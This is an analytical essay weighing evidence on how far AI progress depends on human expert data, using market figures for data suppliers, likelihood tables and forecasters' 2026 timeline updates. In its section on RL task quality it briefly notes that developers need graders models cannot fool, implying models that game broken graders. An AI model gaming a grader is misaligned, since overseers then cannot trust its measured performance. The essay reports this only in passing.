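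No published study seems to compare rates of improvement on checkable and uncheckable work on the same scale. Comparing FrontierMath with the Remote Labor Index can't substitute for such a study, because the two differ in task length, tools required and the quality of the human comparison.

A better study would use pairs of tasks from the same profession. A tax adviser might calculate what a client owes, which a program can check, and then recommend how the client should reorganise a family business, which experts would have to judge. Both tasks should take a person about a day and come with the same records. Each new model would do them alongside typical advisers and a few of the best in the country, and researchers would give everyone an Elo rating for each task. After two years, they could see whether the models' ratings were rising at the same rate on both tasks, and whether progress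 on either slowed near the level of the top advisers.

### Missing context, tools or effort

The gap may have little to do with the training signal. An employee knows what the boss disliked last month, can ask a colleague, and gets a second try, while the models Epoch tested had one attempt and only the context a new employee would have. Better scaffolding also improved results on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that tools matter.

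Models struggle with long, messy work even when a program can grade it, so the lack of a checker doesn't explain all their failures. Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, turns real professional projects into tasks that are graded objectively, without human judges, according to *AI #172*. Models scored below 25% on it in July, The College Fix reported in *‘Far from human level’* (2026). Mantell and Stewart give the example of Slay the Spire, a card game with clear wins and losses. The best models win about 20% of games at the highest difficulty, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

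Missing information doesn't fully explain the models' weaker results either. Models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper still scored below the original on Epoch's research task, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. Astra had all the evidence it needed to avoid its mistake with the token limit, but it didn't check why so many answers were missing. In Epoch's tests, models were consistently worse at open-ended tasks than at clearly defined ones, even though both came with similar context and tools. Perhaps the open-ended tasks depend more on things that nobody writes down. Giving models a year of past drafts and corrections, and several rounds of feedback, would help to show how much they do.

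### What a change in the gap would mean

If a gap like today's had an 80% chance under checkable-only and a 55% chance under experience-scaling, which allows for a delay, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in favour of checkable-only. The ratio drops to about 1.3 for anyone who has already counted the flat results on medical advice and the poor exposition of AI proofs, because those results reflect much the same weakness as the gap. Fast progress on freelance projects hardly changes the ratio, because both trajectories allow models to improve until they reach expert level, and models are still well below that level on these projects.

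For the same reason, a narrowing gap should change a forecast only a little until models approach the level of the best people. The probabilities below are rough judgements about what might happen by the end of 2028.

| Observation | Experience-scaling | Checkable-only | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models match typical professionals on most whole projects | 85% | 75% | 1.1 for experience-scaling |
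| Blind judges prefer models to leading experts in several unrelated fields | 50% | 10% | 5 for experience-scaling |
| Uncheckable work stalls at or below expert level for two years, despite good context and tools, while checkable work improves | 10% | 40% | 4 for checkable-only |

The forecast should move towards checkable-only if legal advice and research design stop improving. A wider gap between them and mathematics is not enough, because mathematics could be speeding up while they also improve every year.

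## Market data on spending for expert human knowledge

No program can judge a legal memo, so AI companies pay lawyers to say what a good one contains. They also buy many other kinds of expert knowledge, and the amount they spend is a clue to how much they still need people. A fall in spending would suggest that models were coming to need less human help. Spending rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, but what the companies bought also changed.

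### What AI companies pay

Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to help train AI models, has the best-documented finances of the suppliers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported in July 2026 that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. Gross revenue is everything customers paid, including the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. About 91% of this revenue came from model developers, and Mercor lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

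A Chinese summary of the same story, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that about two thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. So model developers paid Mercor roughly $560 million in six months, of which the experts received about $410 million.

Larger figures for Mercor are usually run rates, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that the run rate passed $2 billion in June. That implies revenue of about $167 million in June alone, which fits the half-year figure because Mercor was growing fast. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts the run rate at $3 billion by the end of October.

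| Supplier | Period | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Gross revenue, calculated from the 70% growth |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue |
| Mercor | October 2026 | $3 billion | Run rate, estimated |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Reported revenue |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Reported revenue |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | Reported expectation for the whole company |
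| All suppliers | 2025 | Over $10 billion | Rough estimate by investors and insiders |

The figures for Surge AI, Scale AI and the whole sector come from *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge by Dzieza and Field (2025). They warn that there are no good statistics. The revenues of the suppliers they name add up to much less than $10 billion. Scale told them that its data business had nine-figure revenue, which means less than $1 billion. Adding Mercor's revenue for 2025 and Surge's for 2024 gives a little over $2 billion. Surge probably grew in 2025 and there are dozens of smaller suppliers, but the sector estimate could easily be too high.

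Mercor's growth also overstates the market's growth. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Meta's rivals then took their business to other suppliers, and demand at one of them, Handshake, tripled overnight. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to sell to Chinese developers. Mercor's revenue can therefore grow without each model needing more human help.

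In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation thirteen months earlier. Some of that money bought shares from employees. Like the funding for Silver's company, the investment shows what investors expect and is weak evidence of what will happen.

### What the money buys

Suppose a developer wants its model to prepare tax returns. It can buy several kinds of help from tax advisers.

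| Product | What the adviser supplies | How the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A finished return, with the reasoning written out | It imitates the adviser |
| Rating | A choice between two returns that the model prepared | It learns to produce the kind that people prefer |
| Rubric (scoring guide) | A list of what a good return must contain | It practises, and another model scores each attempt |
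| Task in an RL environment | A client's records and the correct figures, for use in a copy of the tax software | It practises, and a program scores each attempt |

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build RL environments. Several agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product as complicated as Slack can cost $300,000, but one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive access to an environment costs four or five times as much.

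Dzieza and Field report that experts often spend ten hours or more on a rubric, and that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. Even at $30 an hour, roughly what Surge pays on its platform, 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each would cost $30 million in wages.

The mix of products is better evidence about the trajectories than total spending. A demonstration shows the model how one person does the work. A task lets the model try hundreds of ways, including some the adviser would never have considered, and the developer can run as many attempts as it can afford. A billion dollars spent on demonstrations mostly buys human examples to imitate, while the same amount spent on tasks buys experience, although people still decide what the model practises and what counts as success.

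Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Better models therefore need harder tasks, which somebody has to be able to write. If a model never succeeds, buyers want a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. Experts can't do this for tasks beyond their own ability, so developers would have to rely on automatic checkers or on models that write their own tasks.

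The mix of products seems to be shifting towards environments where AI agents can practise tasks. Companies that used to sell mainly demonstrations and ratings now sell these as well, and in July Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. But Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, told Dzieza and Field that demand for the older products is still growing too.

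A purchase order doesn't show how a developer will use what it buys. A developer that buys an environment can save a model's successful attempts in it and train another model to imitate them, so the tasks become a source of demonstrations. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer this because large-scale RL is hard to run. Suppliers often don't know which use their customers intend.

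### Human data compared with compute

If models come to need less help from people, spending on human data should fall relative to spending on compute. Both amounts in that ratio have to cover the same companies and the same period. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. Dividing its data spending from the 2025 period by its compute spending from the 2026 period would give about a quarter of the true 2025 ratio.

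The available figures set only rough limits on data spending in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount, which implies about $9.5 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Another $2.7 billion went to running models for customers, leaving $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else.

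| Estimate for 2025 | Human data | Research compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: the full sector estimate, but only OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | $10 billion | $13.6 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic alone, if all its other expenses had been data | $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 71% |
| Low: three named suppliers, and five developers' compute | $2 billion | $42 billion | 5% |

The low estimate assumes that three more large developers each used as much research compute as OpenAI. The true ratio is probably well below the top of this range, because the high estimate leaves out several large buyers' compute and Anthropic certainly paid its staff.

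Comparing costs for a single task avoids having to match spending across companies and years. Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL environments, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. A task that costs $200 would add 8% to that compute bill, and one that costs $2,000 would add 83%. People are therefore a substantial part of the cost of RL, although Mechanize has an interest in making good tasks look cheap relative to compute.

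The most relevant figure for a single company dates from September 2025, when, according to Barber and Denain, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent exactly $1 billion, on a million tasks at $1,000 each, Mechanize's estimate would imply $2.4 billion of compute to train on them. That is a large sum, but a possible one for a company whose compute spending was growing fourfold a year. The report was only about discussions, however, and the amount Anthropic eventually spent could have been quite different.

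It is unclear whether the ratio of human-data spending to compute spending is falling. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If other developers' compute spending grew at a similar pace, human-data spending would have to rise from $10 billion to $30 billion to keep the ratio constant. Mercor's run rate grew even faster, roughly fourfold in ten months, but it was also taking business from its rivals.

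### Why teach skills one at a time?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this spending is a sign that general learners are not close. Developers pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser, and for others that teach it to build financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might one day use. Patel reasons that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, training these skills into them beforehand would be pointless, and that if they can't, artificial general intelligence is not imminent. He thinks the purchases suggest that developers expect models to keep generalising poorly.

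Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel agrees, but points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist's job includes hundreds of other small judgements, many of which change from day to day. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these judgements.

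Some people who sell or study training data see the same pattern. Brendan Foody, who co-founded Mercor, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so developers must build separate tests for everything they want to improve. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that if AI companies were right about where they are heading, their need for human data would fall as performance rose. He sees that need growing instead, and expects high-quality data in each field to become the main bottleneck. Foody has a commercial interest in this view. Mercor tells customers in its announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve.

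Patel disputes that today's kind of RL, with its long list of purchased tasks, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. He does expect AGI within a decade or two, and thinks that learning from experience on the job will be the main source of progress after that.

### What the spending might mean instead

Training on many separate skills may teach a model how to learn new ones. A person who has used ten accounting programs learns an eleventh quickly, and a model might do the same after practising in hundreds of applications. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, practice in mathematics greatly improved one model's planning but made it worse at several other things. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for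 them might be shrinking. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing how many tasks a model needs to master an unfamiliar program before and after it has practised on many others.

Even a company that expects models to learn skills on their own soon has a commercial reason to buy human data now. Suppose it spends $10 million to make a model reliable at spreadsheets and earns an extra $50 million from customers over the next year. The investment pays off even if a later model can learn spreadsheets by itself in an afternoon. Spending on human data is therefore better evidence of what companies expect in the next year or two than of what they expect in ten years.

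Patel considers a version of this objection. He accepts that training a model once to use common tools and sharing the skill among all its copies is efficient, but says people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into 18,797 kinds of task, of which public AI benchmarks cover 924. As a rough estimate, if each kind needed 100 training tasks at $1,000 apiece, teaching all of them would cost about $1.9 billion, which AI companies could easily afford. If a thousand large employers each needed their own version, the cost would rise to $1.9 trillion. Buying skills one at a time could therefore extend AI to much of the economy, but it would become extremely expensive if most of those skills didn't carry over between companies.

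Patel also answers the objection that developers need this clumsy training only until it produces an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. The second point is a strong inference about what companies want to sell. The first looks weaker after a year in which AI systems that don't learn on the job as humans do solved many problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

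Spending on experts may also rise because each hour of their time has become more valuable. If a task has a broken grader, the developer can lose both the task's price and the compute it spends on the task. Suppose 40% of $200 tasks are broken, compared with 10% of $1,000 tasks, and a model learns nothing from training on a broken task.

| Compute per task | Cost per sound task, buying at $200 | Cost per sound task, buying at $1,000 |
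|---|---|---|
| $240 | $733 | $1,378 |
| $2,400 | $4,333 | $3,778 |

When a developer uses little compute on each task, cheap tasks are the better value. When it uses ten times as much compute, it saves money by paying experts five times as much. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe a market like this, in which the hardest part is producing more tasks without lowering quality, and the main quality requirement is a grader that models can't fool. If so, a company could spend more on people because having models practice on tasks was working.

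### Which changes would be informative

Total spending could keep rising for now under all three trajectories, so its growth is weak evidence. A shift from demonstrations towards tasks and rubrics, with continued heavy spending where programs can't grade the work, best fits the checkable-only trajectory. If this combination had a 50% chance under checkable-only and a 40% chance under each of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25 in favour of checkable-only. A forecaster who has already counted the gap between checkable and uncheckable work as evidence should use a ratio closer to 1, because companies buy rubrics largely in response to that gap.

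Future changes could be more informative. These are rough probabilities for what might happen by the end of 2028.

| Change | Human-data-capped | Checkable-only | Experience-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: spending on human data halves while models keep improving at uncheckable work | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Mix: most of the money goes back to demonstrations and ratings | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Ratio: human data falls to a fifth of its 2025 share relative to research compute | 15% | 25% | 45% |
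| Ratio: teaching a model a new profession takes a tenth as many human-written tasks | 10% | 20% | 50% |

A drop in spending on expert data would be weak evidence unless models also continued to improve, because a shortage of investment could cause the same drop. A fall in the ratio of this spending to compute spending would be weaker evidence than a drop in the total, because the ratio could fall just because chips took up more of the budget. The number of tasks a model needs to learn a new profession would address Patel's argument most directly, but only developers can measure it at present.

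Suppliers' revenue can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much human work AI training requires. Developers have been moving the work to their own staff. Barber and Denain's interviewees attribute this partly to suppliers' profit margins and the wish to keep training plans secret. Appen, an Australian company that once dominated the business, was worth more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 and less than $130 million by late 2025. Over the same years, AI companies' spending on human data rose to its highest level yet.

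## Forecasts, and how to update them on the evidence

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into a new forecast. In its odds form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks experience-scaling and checkable-only are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then sees something that is three times as probable under experience-scaling as under checkable-only. Her odds become 3 to 1 for experience-scaling, which is a probability of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The same evidence would move a colleague who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%.

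With three trajectories, she multiplies the probability of each by the likelihood of the observation under it, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(T given the observation) = P(T) × P(observation given T) / (the sum of the same product over all three trajectories)

Suppose the record of game-playing programs had a 40% chance of turning out as it did under the human-data-capped trajectory, 90% under checkable-only and 70% under experience-scaling. Someone who gave each trajectory a one-third probability at first would now give them 20%, 45% and 35%. Only the ratios of the likelihoods matter, so using 4, 9 and 7 would give the same answer.

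### The signposts as numbers

The likelihoods below are illustrative judgements, based on the ratios suggested for each kind of evidence so far. Each row gives the likelihoods for its evidence as if nothing else were known.

| Signpost | Human-data-capped | Checkable-only | Experience-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems about imitation and practice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Superhuman game programs, mostly where an exact score exists | 40% | 90% | 70% |
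| Models learn scored tasks without worked solutions, but self-play tends to level off | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| RL mostly sharpens small models | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Scores keep rising with more RL compute | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Longer reasoning keeps helping, mainly where a model can detect progress | 50% | 85% | 65% |
| RL takes a large share of training compute | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| AI solves many problems that had defeated specialists | 2% | 44% | 36% |
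| Models fall short of experts on work that no program can check | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Spending on experts grows and shifts towards tasks and rubrics | 40% | 50% | 40% |

When the columns are multiplied down, checkable-only comes out 274 times as well supported as the cap, and experience-scaling 57 times as well supported. Those figures are far too extreme because the calculation wrongly treats the rows as independent.

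### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose published RL curves favour one trajectory by a ratio of 4, and a company's decision to buy more RL compute would favour it by 3 if that were the only evidence. Multiplying these ratios gives 12, but the company probably bought the compute because it had seen similar curves. Once a forecaster knows about the curves, the purchase is hardly surprising under either trajectory, so its ratio might be only 1.2. The correct product is then 4.8. Starting from even odds, this puts the probability of the favoured trajectory at 83%, rather than the 92% implied by a ratio of 12.

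The table has two large overlaps of this kind. The curves, the compute shares and the results without worked solutions mattered mainly as early signs that AI might pass the best humans, which it has now done in mathematics. Six rows also favour checkable-only over experience-scaling for much the same reason: AI does best where something can score its attempts. Multiplying the six together favours checkable-only by nearly 5 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because they are closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

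One remedy is to start with the strongest evidence and ask what each later item adds. The weights below are relative to the cap.

| Evidence, in the order counted | Human-data-capped | Checkable-only | Experience-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems | 1 | 22 | 18 |
| Work that no program can check | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Games, training without human examples, and longer reasoning | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
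| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 28.6 | 14.9 |

The last group adds nothing because its parts roughly cancel. The sharpening experiments are slight evidence for the cap, while the RL curves and compute shares are slight evidence against it. Spending on experts largely reflects the gap between checkable and uncheckable work, which is already included in the second row.

A sceptic might start out thinking that human data probably limits AI progress, while an enthusiast expects AI to keep improving with more experience.

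| | Human-data-capped | Checkable-only | Experience-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, before the evidence | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Sceptic, multiplying every row | 0.8% | 88% | 11% |
| Sceptic, allowing for overlap | 6% | 72% | 22% |
| Enthusiast, before the evidence | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Enthusiast, multiplying every row | 0.1% | 71% | 29% |
| Enthusiast, allowing for overlap | 0.6% | 49% | 51% |

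The evidence brings the sceptic and the enthusiast close to agreement about the cap. It is much less decisive about whether practice will carry over to work without a checker: the sceptic still favours checkable-only by about 3 to 1, and the enthusiast is evenly split. The careless calculation would have moved even the enthusiast firmly towards checkable-only.

The starting probabilities have to leave out all the evidence in the table. Someone who formed a view of AI after watching AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol has already used part of the evidence in the second row, and would count it twice by updating on that row.

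### Inputs, selected successes and hindsight

Inputs such as compute budgets and payments to experts show only what a company expects, so they should shift a forecast less than results do. They can also be hard to interpret. Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), an interview with JS Denain of Epoch AI, discusses an OpenAI chart in which researchers' spending on the company's coding agent, Codex, doubled every month. Denain thought this was some evidence that the researchers were getting a lot of value from Codex. But he pointed out that they may have used ChatGPT for similar work before, in which case part of the growth came from switching tools.

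Results have a different problem, because companies tend to publish the good ones. Suppose a useless training method has a 10% chance of looking good in an experiment, and a useful one has an 80% chance. A good result from a single experiment then favours the method being useful by 8 to 1. If a laboratory ran ten such experiments and announced only that at least one had gone well, the ratio would fall to about 1.5 to 1, because even a useless method would produce at least one good result 65% of the time. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely she was to hear the news if the method were useless, as well as if it were useful. Counts of attempts and failures help her estimate this.

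People can also easily convince themselves after seeing a result that their favourite theory had predicted it. The best protection is to write down probabilities in advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did something similar in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in.

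Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts and those of several groups. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were further off than AI experts. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

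His figures for mathematics give reason to doubt the table above. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Likelihoods of 44% and 36% for a year of such results look high beside those estimates, and hindsight probably inflated them.

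That matters less if the likelihood under the cap is inflated too. Reducing 40% to 8% and 2% to 0.4% leaves the ratio at 20. But if the figure under the cap stayed at 2%, the ratio would fall to 4, and the sceptic would end up giving the cap a 24% probability instead of 6%. Reducing both figures seems more reasonable, because a limit at the level of the best experts would make dozens of such solutions nearly impossible. Even so, much of the conclusion depends on the likelihood under the cap, which nobody can measure.

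### From trajectories to dates

People usually want to know when something will happen. The trajectories contribute to a date through a weighted average, called a mixture:

P(event by a date) = sum over trajectories of P(trajectory) × P(event by that date, given the trajectory)

Suppose judges in blind comparisons prefer AI's work to that of leading experts in several unrelated fields where no program can check the work. The middle columns below are again rough judgements, and the last two columns use the probabilities that the sceptic and the enthusiast reached after allowing for overlap.

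| By the end of | If capped | If checkable-only | If experience-scaling | Sceptic's forecast | Enthusiast's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 18% | 30% |
| 2032 | 2% | 25% | 85% | 37% | 56% |

For 2028, the sceptic's figure is 0.06 × 1% + 0.72 × 10% + 0.22 × 50%, or about 18%. The enthusiast's median date is before the end of 2032 and the sceptic's is after, although they agree on every number in the middle columns. Averaging the median dates from each trajectory wouldn't work, because under a cap the event may never happen, so it has no median date.

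New evidence can change either part of the formula: the probabilities of the trajectories or the timing of events within each one. A blind comparison of legal advice would mostly change the probabilities. Evidence that research is speeding up mostly changes the timing, since faster research would bring even a capped system to its limit sooner. Forecasters' largest updates in 2026 were mainly about timing.

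### What moved forecasters in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts regularly, so readers can follow its reasoning. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028.

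By August his median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combined three methods of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be. The methods used the length of the coding tasks that AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. Each forecaster weighted the three, as in the mixture formula. The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that the methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because all three feed into the same model of how fast AI progresses.

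A simplified version of the second method shows how such a forecast works. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up's excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028. Eli Lifland was less confident in August, with an overall median of January 2030 and a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

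The big change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. METR's public evidence comes largely from an internal version of Epoch AI's benchmark index.

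Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. He had also given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that would let a company replace all its human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Now every member of the team expects it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

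The team updated its dates by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of roughly 1 for the futures that match and 0 for the rest. The median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. It moved later when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because a smaller recent rise fits slower growth. The method is sound, but so few simulations matched that the result depends heavily on whatever unusual assumptions they share. The team has not worked out why its model gave the observed speed-up such a low probability.

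Their simpler extrapolations mostly point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These are again not independent, because they draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity and Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated. Anything misleading or unusual about Anthropic could affect all of them.

In April, August and November, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates earlier. A forecaster who can predict the direction of her next update should make it now, so a long run of updates in one direction would suggest that she was reacting too slowly. Kokotajlo's three are weak evidence of that, since three updates would all go the same way by chance one time in four.

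In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why METR's finding implies a large effect on researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments isn't growing any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in discoveries, or about four- to ninefold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, raises this to perhaps tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

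*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of material they can't see.

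How far a forecaster should update on the report also depends on what they already believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only a minor update, arguing that people inside the companies had been giving much the same warning for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A small update was right for anyone who had believed those warnings. Once an outside team agreed, forecasters who had dismissed the warnings as marketing had good reason to update more.

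The METR report should change the odds among the three trajectories only a little. As Lorica notes, much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where the checkable-only and experience-scaling trajectories both predict rapid gains. But AI research also takes a lot of judgement, for instance about which experiments are worth running, so a large speed-up slightly favours experience-scaling, by perhaps 1.1 to 1. The ratio would be higher if AI made those judgements better than the best researchers.

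Other forecasts that rest on the same acceleration should also get little weight here. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The article connects this to AI speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October Demis Hassabis put artificial general intelligence two to three years away. The date alone doesn't show which observations it is based on. It also concerns roughly human-level ability, which all three trajectories allow, so a forecaster could accept it and still believe that human data sets the limit.

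Denain was more cautious in September, before METR's report came out. He told Lambert that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence that AI progress would soon sustain its own acceleration, or that AI would soon do the whole job of an AI researcher. He also doubted that company insiders were seeing something hidden from outsiders that would justify much greater alarm. His judgement too is about the speed of research and hardly bears on which trajectory holds.

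Another discussion that month dealt more directly with what experience can teach. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, described a scenario in which AI became extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap remained between those environments and the real world. This scenario is close to the checkable-only trajectory, and he thought it unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation in practice.

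John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab agreed with Millidge about what could go wrong, and added that progress might keep running into areas where models have worse judgement or can't check their own work well enough. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wondered how far the current combination of neural network design and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. All three were answering a question that assumed progress had disappointed. Their replies describe how the limits might arise, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as three predictions that progress will disappoint.
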